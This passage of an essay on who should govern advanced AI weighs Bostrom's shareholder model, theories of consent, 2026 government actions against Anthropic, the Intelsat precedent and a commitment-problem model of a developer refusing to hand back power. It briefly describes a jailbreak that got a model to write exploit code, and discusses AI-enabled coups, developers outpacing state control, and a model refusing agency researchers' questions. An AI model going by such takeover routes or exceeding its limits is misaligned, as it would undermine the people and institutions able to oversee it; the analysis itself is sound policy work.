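Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that it is about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. For a national project it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. (When the members of one group hold equal amounts and everyone else holds nothing, the coefficient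 equals the share of people who hold nothing.) Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but argues that they would probably have even less under a national project or a privately held company.

This comparison treats owning shares and having influence as the same thing, although Bostrom's own model allows some shares to carry a thousand times as many votes as others. When Anthropic listed, for example, anybody with a suitable brokerage account could buy some of the roughly 980 million shares on offer and so share in the profits, but these buyers can't outvote the founders or the trust.

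Bostrom has a stronger argument when he doubts that a government project would stay democratic. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and Harry Truman didn't know about it while he was vice president. AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda and policing, so whoever ran a secret project might be able to stage a coup. Bostrom would rather have a company and a government that can each obstruct the other.

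There is good reason not to trust a government with sole control of AGI, but that doesn't make a company fit to govern. An elected government that used AGI to cancel elections would break rules that its voters, judges and soldiers all recognise. A company could rule a country for a century without holding an election or breaking its charter, because the charter gives residents no vote.

Bostrom does not claim that companies should govern either, since in his model the state still makes the law. He intends the model only for the years before full superintelligence. It works if the state can keep up with the company, but he doubts that ordinary regulation could do so during an intelligence explosion. He observes that nobody runs a military campaign by issuing regulations, and that much would depend on the values and competence of whoever happened to hold the key positions. He suggests putting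 officials inside the company or creating a board to oversee it continuously.

The foreign data centres would then become a problem, because they would protect the company from a government with good reason to stop it as well as from one that wanted to steal its profits.

### Consent and results

Better voting rules and more shareholders would still leave most people governed by an organisation they hadn't chosen. When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered that no one had. He added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI.

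Obsolete finds such discomfort inadequate. It accuses Amodei of claiming the primary say over AI because he is the best at building it, and compares him to an entrepreneur who invents nuclear weapons and is merely open to governments having a say in their use. In September 2026 CBS asked Amodei whether he would give the technology to the government. He said he would give it to the right combination of governments, then softened this to "some kind of joint governance" that would take years to arrange. He reasoned that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. But he also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2027. If it does, and joint governance takes as long as he expects, his company will be making the decisions in the meantime.

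A company can grow rich legitimately because every customer chooses to buy from it, but choosing to buy isn't consenting to be governed. Someone who pays Anthropic to check a spreadsheet has agreed only to buy that help, and people who have never used Claude haven't agreed to anything.

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can come under another person's political power without agreeing to it. Hardly anyone formally agrees to a government, so Locke added that people consent tacitly by living in a country, or even by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant isn't free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when he could only leave by jumping into the sea. If banks, clinics and the tax office all required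 people to use Corrin's AI, using it would likewise show little or no consent to Corrin's rule.

Partly for this reason, many philosophers put more weight on procedure. Somebody who loses a fair election has a reason to accept the result, because she had the same vote as everybody else and may win next time. Residents governed by a company have no such reason to accept what its shareholders' meeting decides.

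Voters might still choose to be governed by a company. In a survey of 24 countries that Forethought cites, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army. The procedural objection is to a developer that takes power without asking or that nobody can remove afterwards, so it would mostly disappear if the developer won a fair referendum and voters could later dismiss it.

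Other philosophers judge an authority by what it does for people. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally justified if people would act better on their own reasons by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. This is probably true of a patient who takes the dose her doctor prescribes. A sufficiently good AI might therefore have real authority over many things without being elected. *Obsolete* partly agrees. It says that if robot surgeons became much better than human ones, it might be unethical to let people operate on each other, and that letting people run other things might come to feel like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship.

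But an authority has to pass Raz's test separately for each subject, and he makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Corrin may know better than a resident whether a bridge is safe, but that doesn't mean it should decide whom she marries or how she votes.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right about something doesn't make a person the boss of everyone else. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and in politics they also disagree about what counts as success. Suppose Corrin closes 300 village schools and buses the children to better ones in town. Exam results rise and Corrin reports a success, but the parents reply that their villages are dying. More exam data won't settle whether the closures were a success, and Corrin decides which data to collect.

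Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason to object to rule by a company even if the results are excellent by everyone's standards. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time. People living under a developer they couldn't remove would be in the same position.

It seems that good results can make up for a lack of consent only within limits. A flood-warning system needs no referendum, because almost everybody wants to avoid drowning, anyone can see whether the warnings were accurate, and the public can replace the system if they weren't. A developer working as a contractor can meet those conditions, but one with a decisive strategic advantage can't, because nobody could replace it.

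### Asking the public

Developers have tried to narrow the gap by consulting people about the rules their models follow. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions, then trained an experimental model on the results. In 2025, OpenAI asked a similar number of people in several countries about its own rules and changed some of those rules in response.

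This is more than most companies do, and it can reveal rules that the staff would have missed or got wrong. It can also reach people who aren't customers. But Obsolete dismisses it as "market research" and predicts that the public would reject AGI altogether if asked. Obsolete offers no poll to support that prediction, but the complaint that nobody asked the public doesn't depend on how people would vote.

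Amodei suggested going further in a podcast interview in February 2026, when he said that systems of representative government might contribute to the constitution that guides Claude. He wouldn't do it yet, because legislatures are so slow. He is surely right that a parliament couldn't approve every edit to a document that a company revises often. But it could set a few limits that the company may not cross, or take the power to strike out a rule within a certain number of months, as parliaments already do with regulations that ministers write.

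Consultation would start to resemble consent if the company had to follow the answers, but so far developers have kept the final decision. Even a binding American vote would leave out the 95.8 per cent of humanity that Bostrom worries about, many of whom would be using the same models.

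## The case that governments would take control first

Many people expect that an AI developer will never get to make rules for anyone, because every developer is a company in some country, and that country has police, courts and an army. If they are right, it matters much less whether the developer consults the public. In their view, people who argue about which AI company would rule most wisely have forgotten that governments will act too.

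The argument is mostly that a state has power over the things a developer needs. It can find the developer's chips, which sit in large buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and it can freeze the developer's bank accounts and stop its staff from leaving the country. Officials don't need to understand machine learning to notice that a company is becoming able to defy them, and they would probably act before it could. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence.

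Governments have taken over whole industries before. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson used a power Congress had given him to take control of the American railways for the war, and the government ran them until 1920. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but Congress had given him no such power. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to seize the mills, and the owners got them back.

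An AI developer would be harder to take over than a railway. Soldiers who occupied its offices might get the model weights, but the people who know how to train the next model could resign. But a state can also control a company without owning it, by refusing to buy from it or forbidding it to sell. The American government did both to Anthropic in 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

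Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a clause, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from a later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises. Hegseth's wording would make the law the only limit on what the military did with Claude, whereas Anthropic's would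 also let the company rule out some lawful uses.

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. On the other side, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers, so a company that won't let them use its software for weapons is a risk to the supply chain (relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

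On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later his department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and President Trump banned its products across the government.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the adversary law. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public views on AI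 safety, and she also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no malice and that Hegseth's judgement only had to be reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted two pieces of evidence against the company. Claude had turned away questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Judge Gregory Katsas, in the majority, wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority thought Hegseth had acted because negotiations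 failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as requiring malicious intent.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivering it, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The law firm asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk too.

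On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion stands unless the full court decides otherwise. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

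The dispute shows that a government can hurt a developer that refuses its demands. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the company kept its two limits, and on 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Hegseth used the Pentagon's power as a very large customer that can also tell its other suppliers what to buy. He didn't seize Claude, replace Anthropic's directors or stop the company from training new models. The Pentagon could also turn to Anthropic's competitors, so the dispute is poor evidence about a developer with no competitors.

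### The directive of 12 June

The Commerce Department went further in June. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

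What happened next is disputed. According to David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also reports Anthropic's account, which is that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws it exposed were minor.

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use Fable or Mythos, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

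The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a draft rule for comment. It had sent such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but no government official had used export law to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible for model weights but doubtful for ordinary use over the internet, where the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. A related problem, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is that the letter named the models themselves rather than any particular dangerous output.

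Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It said other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set in law by Congress and based on technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives said in an open letter that the threat was overstated.

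Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks risky requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stops Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group had over 100 members, including federal agencies. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

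In exchange, Anthropic promised to show officials its most advanced models before releasing them, tell them about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick described the outcome in stronger terms, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports. Yet an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any compulsory licensing of AI models. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but gave no criteria for doing so and no right of appeal.

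This is probably the best evidence that governments would take control first. A company that investors had valued at $965 billion in May withdrew its best product on a Friday evening because of a letter it thought was mistaken. No official had to threaten to send police, and the government gained a say over future releases.

But Anthropic did the switching off itself, and it had good reasons to. It depended on American courts, banks and customers. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove thinks open hostility with the administration could have prevented the sale. A developer that expected to be beyond the government's reach within a month would have much less to lose by refusing.

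As Anthropic describes it, the June directive covered only foreigners' access, so the company's American staff could have kept using both models, including for AI research. An intelligence explosion would mostly take place inside the developer, among copies of a model that no customer had used. The directive shows that a state can stop a company from selling a model, but stopping the company from using it on its own computers would require inspectors in the data centres, or at least someone there who reports to the government.

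Neither model gave Anthropic anything like a decisive strategic advantage. When the company repeated Amazon's exploit demonstration, every model it tried could produce the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Mythos was better than other models at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Anthropic, but it couldn't have protected the company from the police.

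Only one government exercised this control. Customers in Paris and Tokyo lost Fable because of a decision in Washington, and their own governments could neither prevent the loss nor restore access. If states take control this way, one or two of them will control AI, and the others will be in much the same position as the companies' customers.

### How much a short lead is worth

A government has more time to act if the leading developer is only slightly ahead, and today's leads are short. The top American companies have stayed within a few months of one another, as Cotra observed, and none can count on keeping first place for long. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models. In January 2026 it put the average gap between the best Chinese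 and American models since 2023 at seven months.

These gaps would represent more progress if AI were speeding up the research. A developer might be two months ahead when its AI starts to speed up its work, with its closest rival getting the same speed-up on reaching that point two months later. In those two months, the leader would make its usual two months of progress multiplied by the speed-up. The table applies the same calculation to a country that is seven months behind.

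| Speed-up of research | A two-month lead becomes | A seven-month lead becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 4 months of ordinary progress | 14 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 70 months, nearly 6 years |
| 50 times | 100 months, over 8 years | 350 months, over 29 years |

Companies now have leads of roughly four months, and no company has used such a lead to conquer anything. A lead of a hundred months would be very different, since the best language models could barely write a coherent paragraph a hundred months before Fable 5 came out.

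The calculation assumes that the speed-up stays constant, which is doubtful. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so a chip shortage might reduce a nominal fiftyfold speed-up to fivefold. A rival could also steal the weights and wipe out the lead in a day. Research progress doesn't automatically become power, either. A developer that makes eight years' worth of algorithmic progress in two months still has only those two months to build drones or factories, though it could break into computers much sooner.

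However much research a developer fits into a two-month lead, the government still has two months to respond. The Commerce Department sent its letter three days after Fable's release. So even a very fast intelligence explosion would probably leave officials enough time to order a shutdown, if they knew what was happening and were willing to do so.

### Why a government might not act

Officials might not know about a developer's best model. They heard about the Fable jailbreak because Fable was a public product that Amazon could test. A developer that kept its best model for its own use would have no outside testers, and Anthropic's promise of early access applies to models it intends to release. The June executive order relies on developers to come forward voluntarily. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a congressman asked at a hearing whether the government could make the next developer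 come forward, an official replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal". Those tools limit who gets a model, and officials have to know that a model exists before they can use them.

A developer would find it difficult to keep its work completely secret. Employees talk, electricity companies know how much power a data centre draws, and intelligence agencies can spy on a company at home more easily than on a foreign army. The developer could hide how capable a model was more easily than it could hide that it was running a very large system. Officials might then know for weeks that something was going on without being sure that it justified a shutdown.

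Governments might also know what a developer has built but depend on the company too much to act against it. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support American operations in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed, and the Pentagon's own order to remove Claude allowed 180 days. In May, two months after Hegseth's designation of Anthropic, Michael called an earlier version of Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and patching vulnerabilities. His department was excluding Anthropic from its supply chain while the wider government worked out how to handle that model.

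Claude had competitors, so replacing it was a nuisance rather than a disaster. If Corrin's AI flew the air force's drones and defended the power grid, and the next best system were eight years behind, a minister who ordered Corrin to shut down would disarm his own country. He might put off the order until he was certain it was necessary, and by then it might be too late. Katsas's worry about a model that fails during an operation is reasonable. It is also a reason for an army not to depend on one supplier, whether or not the supplier has ethical objections.

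Fast progress weakens some parts of a government more than others. The executive branch got Fable withdrawn in hours. The appeals court ruled nearly seven months after Hegseth's determination, and in late November Anthropic was still waiting to learn whether the full court would hear the case. If AI made research ten times faster, nearly six years of ordinary progress would happen in those seven months. A judge who took that long would be ruling on a model that nobody used any more, and legislators usually take longer than courts.

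So even if governments do act first, they will act mostly through officials who can do so by letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official at the hearing, said that other departments had not reviewed the June order and that the law didn't require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they have no formal vote on such letters.

### When the government joins the developer

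A state might not check a developer if the two find each other useful. The government could give the developer contracts, electricity and protection from competitors, and the developer could give the government capabilities that no other state has. To outsiders, this arrangement might look like regulation. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request, according to Spencer Fane. Officials who help decide which companies get the best AI may be keeping it from criminals, but they could later use the same influence to keep it from newspapers and opposition parties.

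Personal ties could bind a government to its suppliers without a formal takeover. On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel to advise on the military's future technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril. They work under Michael, the official who has led the public case against Anthropic. Three watchdog groups sued, alleging that the panel breaks a federal law on open meetings and balanced membership. On 23 November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve records and called the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).

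The judge has not decided whether the panel is lawful. The panel only advises, and MITRE, the nonprofit that runs it, says taking part brings no advantage in winning contracts. This falls far short of a company and a government ruling together, but people who sell technology to the military are helping to decide, mostly out of public view, what kind of military it should become.

Whoever runs the executive branch may have an easier route to unchecked control than any company. A company would have to defeat or absorb the state, while a president already commands the army, the police and the intelligence agencies, and may have won an election that makes people inclined to obey. But a president, like a chief executive, depends on people who can refuse an order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work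 of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse.

Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for autonomous weapons, which need no soldier willing to fire them, or for mass surveillance, which needs few analysts when AI runs it. This doesn't show that Hegseth wanted either for a bad purpose. He asked for lawful uses, and an elected government can fairly object when a private company decides what its army may do. Anthropic's limits also gave little protection against an abusive president, who could have bought a similar system from someone else.

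Still, the word "lawful" protects people only if someone outside the executive can decide what it means before the harm is done. A supplier's refusal at least gains time and makes the government find another supplier or explain to Congress why it needs the weapon. If the appeals court's ruling stands, other companies will have seen what can happen to them if they refuse.

In 2026, Lin ruled against the administration, and members of Congress from both parties questioned how Kessler's agency uses its powers. These checks worked at about their usual speed, which was fast enough because AI progress was still slow enough that an 18-day shutdown changed little.

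Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to set proper standards if the government is going to switch models on and off. One possible rule would let officials stop a model at once by letter, as they did in June, but end the order after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, Lutnick would have needed a judge's approval by 26 June. The same law could require a judge's consent before the executive took over a developer or gained sole use of its best model, so that officials couldn't avoid judicial review by taking over or partnering with the company they were supposed to restrain.

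## The case for holding power briefly and handing it over

An emergency order that lapses after 14 days applies the old idea that people can risk giving someone exceptional power if it ends on a date they fix in advance. The Roman republic appointed dictators on those terms, to take command in a war or other crisis for at most six months. For about three centuries, dictators generally stepped down on time. Some people would like whoever leads in AI to act as a similar caretaker. The leader would use its lead to get the world through the most dangerous years, make as few permanent decisions as possible, and then hand over power to a government that other people had had time to design.

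A caretaker can hold power without knowing who should govern a world with superintelligence. It needs acceptable rules for a few years and a reason to hand over power afterwards, though the reason is much harder to arrange than the rules.

### A temporary coalition of democracies

Forethought has sketched such an arrangement for a group of governments, because it would rather governments built AGI than a company. It holds these views weakly, claiming only that each feature of the arrangement becomes more attractive if the first AGI project might turn into a world government, and that other considerations might outweigh this.

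Forethought wants several governments to have real control over the project, so that if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. But it would let only democracies govern, partly because a project run by the whole world would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pressing for one might lead it to build AGI alone. Another reason is that people in the countries most likely to join are less supportive of authoritarian rule. In one survey, 31 per cent of them approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with 64 per cent of people across 24 countries.

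Forethought also thinks that admitting every country would add little moral diversity, which it measures in orders of magnitude. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is eight tenfold steps, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is about one. On that scale, giving a lone dictator nine colleagues counts for as much as giving a vote to the seven billion people outside a coalition of 800 million. This may be a fair way to count moral views, because the millionth person to join probably brings fewer new ones than the second, but it is a poor measure of consent, since all seven billion would live with the coalition's decisions.

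The coalition's members would agree at the start to renegotiate everything after a set number of years. Forethought's reason is that designing a world government for the period after AGI is very hard, and people will do it better once they have had more time to think and AGI to help them. One drawback is that advice on what should replace the coalition would come from an AI that the coalition controls.

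Until then, each country would have a fixed share of the votes. Forethought worries that AGI will make very rapid population growth possible, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robot childminders. Suppose three countries have 100 million people each, and one of them creates 400 million digital citizens. If every citizen had a vote, that country's share of the votes would rise from a third to 71 per cent, whereas under fixed shares it would stay at a third.

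The shares would also differ in size. If each country had one vote, the citizens of about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. That seems arbitrary, and the United States would be unlikely to sign. Forethought admits that weights based on today's populations could become very unfair if they never changed. In the example, 500 million people would together have the same voting power as the 100 million next door, and some of the 500 million might have a good claim to more. A renegotiation date would help by limiting how long unfair weights could last.

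Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and believable assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the data centres.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* turns these ideas into a plan with a draft treaty. Its author thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and members would share control of the computers and weights. These aims partly conflict, because a monopoly removes the rivals who might stop a project that went wrong. The other members would therefore need to be able to restrain the United States from inside the project.

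### What Amodei offered

Dario Amodei briefly seemed to offer something similar in his September 2026 CBS interview, when he said he would give Anthropic's technology to "the right combination of governments". The interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, then asked whether he was willing to hand over the company. In the longer version of the exchange that Obsolete quotes, he said of a combination of elected governments, "I don't know about handing over", and suggested oversight or joint governance instead. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* also shows him backing away from a handover, but omits his remark that joint governance would be "the work of years".

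Amodei has not promised to hand over anything. He agrees with Forethought that several democracies are safer than one government, but he has given no date or voting rules, and Anthropic would apparently keep running its models under government supervision. He told CBS it was "very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and told CNN the same weekend that the technology "belongs to all of us", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could*.

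Obsolete goes further than Amodei's answers justify when it concludes that there is no world in which he would fully subordinate himself to any government. He also told CBS that a mandatory kill switch for risky AI could be a good idea, and a company that a government can switch off is subordinate to it in at least one important way. He was less hopeful about governments acting together. He mentioned the nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union as a possible model for limiting the speed of AI progress, but said he didn't know whether such a limit was possible.

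### How Comsat ran the world's satellites

The best precedent for a planned handover involves a private American company and Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies set up Intelsat.

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. One suggestion he accepted was a satellite system for the whole world, including poor countries that might otherwise turn to the Soviets. The telephone company AT&T was already planning its own system, but it would probably have served only rich countries. Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962. Telephone and telegraph carriers owned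 half its shares and the public owned the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

The United States had enough money and technology to build a global communications satellite system alone, and no ally had pressed it to share. It still negotiated, and in August 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Article VIII, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), put Comsat in charge of the satellites, from design to daily operation. Comsat answered to a committee on which each member's vote matched its share of the costs.

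Comsat had 61.0 per cent of the votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. (Forethought puts Comsat's share at 60.1 per cent, but the treaty's figures add up to 100 only with 61.0.) When new countries joined, the existing members' shares shrank in proportion, but the newcomers together could never take more than 17 per cent. Comsat would therefore keep at least 83 per cent of its original share, or about 50.6 per cent of all votes.

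Comsat still couldn't decide everything by itself. On fourteen subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets and launches, a decision needed at least 12.5 points on top of Comsat's own vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at first Comsat needed some European support. If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement on some of these subjects fell to 8.5, and the Europeans could no longer block a decision that Comsat and those three countries supported. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously.

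Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the American government then had three months to call a conference, which it did. The members had hoped to replace the interim agreements by January 1970, but they didn't settle a text until May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The new agreements took effect in February 1973.

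| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat under contract until 1979, then Intelsat itself |
| American votes | 61 per cent at first, always more than half | At most 40 per cent, however much it used the system |
| Governing bodies | One committee, with votes by share of costs | An assembly of states, a meeting of investors and a board |
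| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

Under the definitive agreement (INTELSAT, 1971), each state has one vote in the assembly, and substantive decisions need two-thirds of the states voting. But the assembly can mostly only make recommendations on general policy.

The agreements also required a management contract for the transition. Comsat's duties included negotiating contracts, arranging launches and planning the use of frequencies on Intelsat's behalf (COMSAT, 1974). Its management ended on schedule when the contract expired on 11 February 1979. According to Whalen (2014), in *The Rise and Fall of COMSAT*, the company had probably had a decade to prepare. Two of the businesses it started in the meantime cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, so it did not give up the role for a better opportunity.

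### Why Comsat left

The Americans could promise to share power later because they expected to lose some of it anyway. Everyone at the 1964 talks thought the American lead in satellites would shrink and that Europe would bargain from a stronger position in a few years. American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible, but they cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. Later votes mattered less once the members had made that choice. The Americans wanted satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because their ground stations were simpler and cheaper, which would help poor countries join.

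A lead in AI might grow instead. Forethought admits that the United States might be less willing to make this trade if its dominance increased over time. During an intelligence explosion, the leader would be promising to give up something that became more valuable every month.

The Americans also still needed other countries. A satellite over the Atlantic could connect calls to Paris only if someone in France ran a ground station. The satellites also needed radio frequencies, allocated by an international body in which every nation had one vote. The United States currently depends on its allies even more for AI, because nobody can yet replace TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands in the chip supply chain. But Forethought notes that this could change once the Americans own enough chips to develop AGI. If so, the allies would lose much of their influence at about the time they needed it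 to enforce the handover.

Comsat could hardly have refused to leave. It existed because of an act of Congress, and the American government owned every rocket that could launch its satellites. Once Washington had agreed that Comsat's management would end, the company could complain but was in no position to defy its own government. An AI developer with a decisive strategic advantage would have no government above it that could force it to give up power.

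It also helped that nobody lost much. Comsat continued to sell satellite services, the United States kept the largest vote, and its army had separate satellites it didn't have to share. By contrast, handing over the world's most capable AI would mean giving up military power, and probably the means to get more of it.

Intelsat therefore shows that a leading country will sometimes accept a temporary majority and then give it up, even when the talks run three years late, but it is weak evidence about a leader that no longer needs other countries' cooperation. Forethought doesn't claim otherwise, and leaves open whether anybody could enforce the members' commitments if one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage.

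### The commitment problem

A developer might promise to give up power but no longer have an interest in doing so when the time comes. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can arise even if the developer was sincere when it made the promise.

Suppose Corrin promises to run a country's economy for three years and then leave. Staying in power would be worth 30 units to Corrin, in money or anything else it values. Before Corrin has a commanding lead, the courts would have a 0.8 probability of punishing it for staying, and it would lose 50 units if they did. Its expected loss from staying is 0.8 × 50 = 40 units, more than the 30 it would gain, so it would leave.

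Three years later, Corrin's AI runs the police computers and the court's filing system. The law and the penalty haven't changed, but the probability that a court could enforce them has fallen to 0.2. The expected loss is now 0.2 × 50, or 10, so Corrin gains 20 units on average by staying.

Parliament might try to fix this by raising the penalty. At a probability of 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed 150 units to deter Corrin, and by then Corrin may be powerful enough to push the probability lower still. It would be better to keep the probability above 0.6, so that a penalty of 50 outweighs the gain of 30.

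The 30 units might reflect concern for public safety rather than greed. Corrin's directors might believe, perhaps correctly, that the new government will be careless with AI and that leaving on time would put millions of lives at risk. But they would believe the same thing if they had merely grown used to being in charge, and outsiders couldn't easily tell the difference.

Other countries can do this calculation in advance. If they expect Corrin to stay in power, its promise won't reassure them, and they have a reason to sabotage Corrin while they still can. A credible promise would therefore make Corrin safer too.

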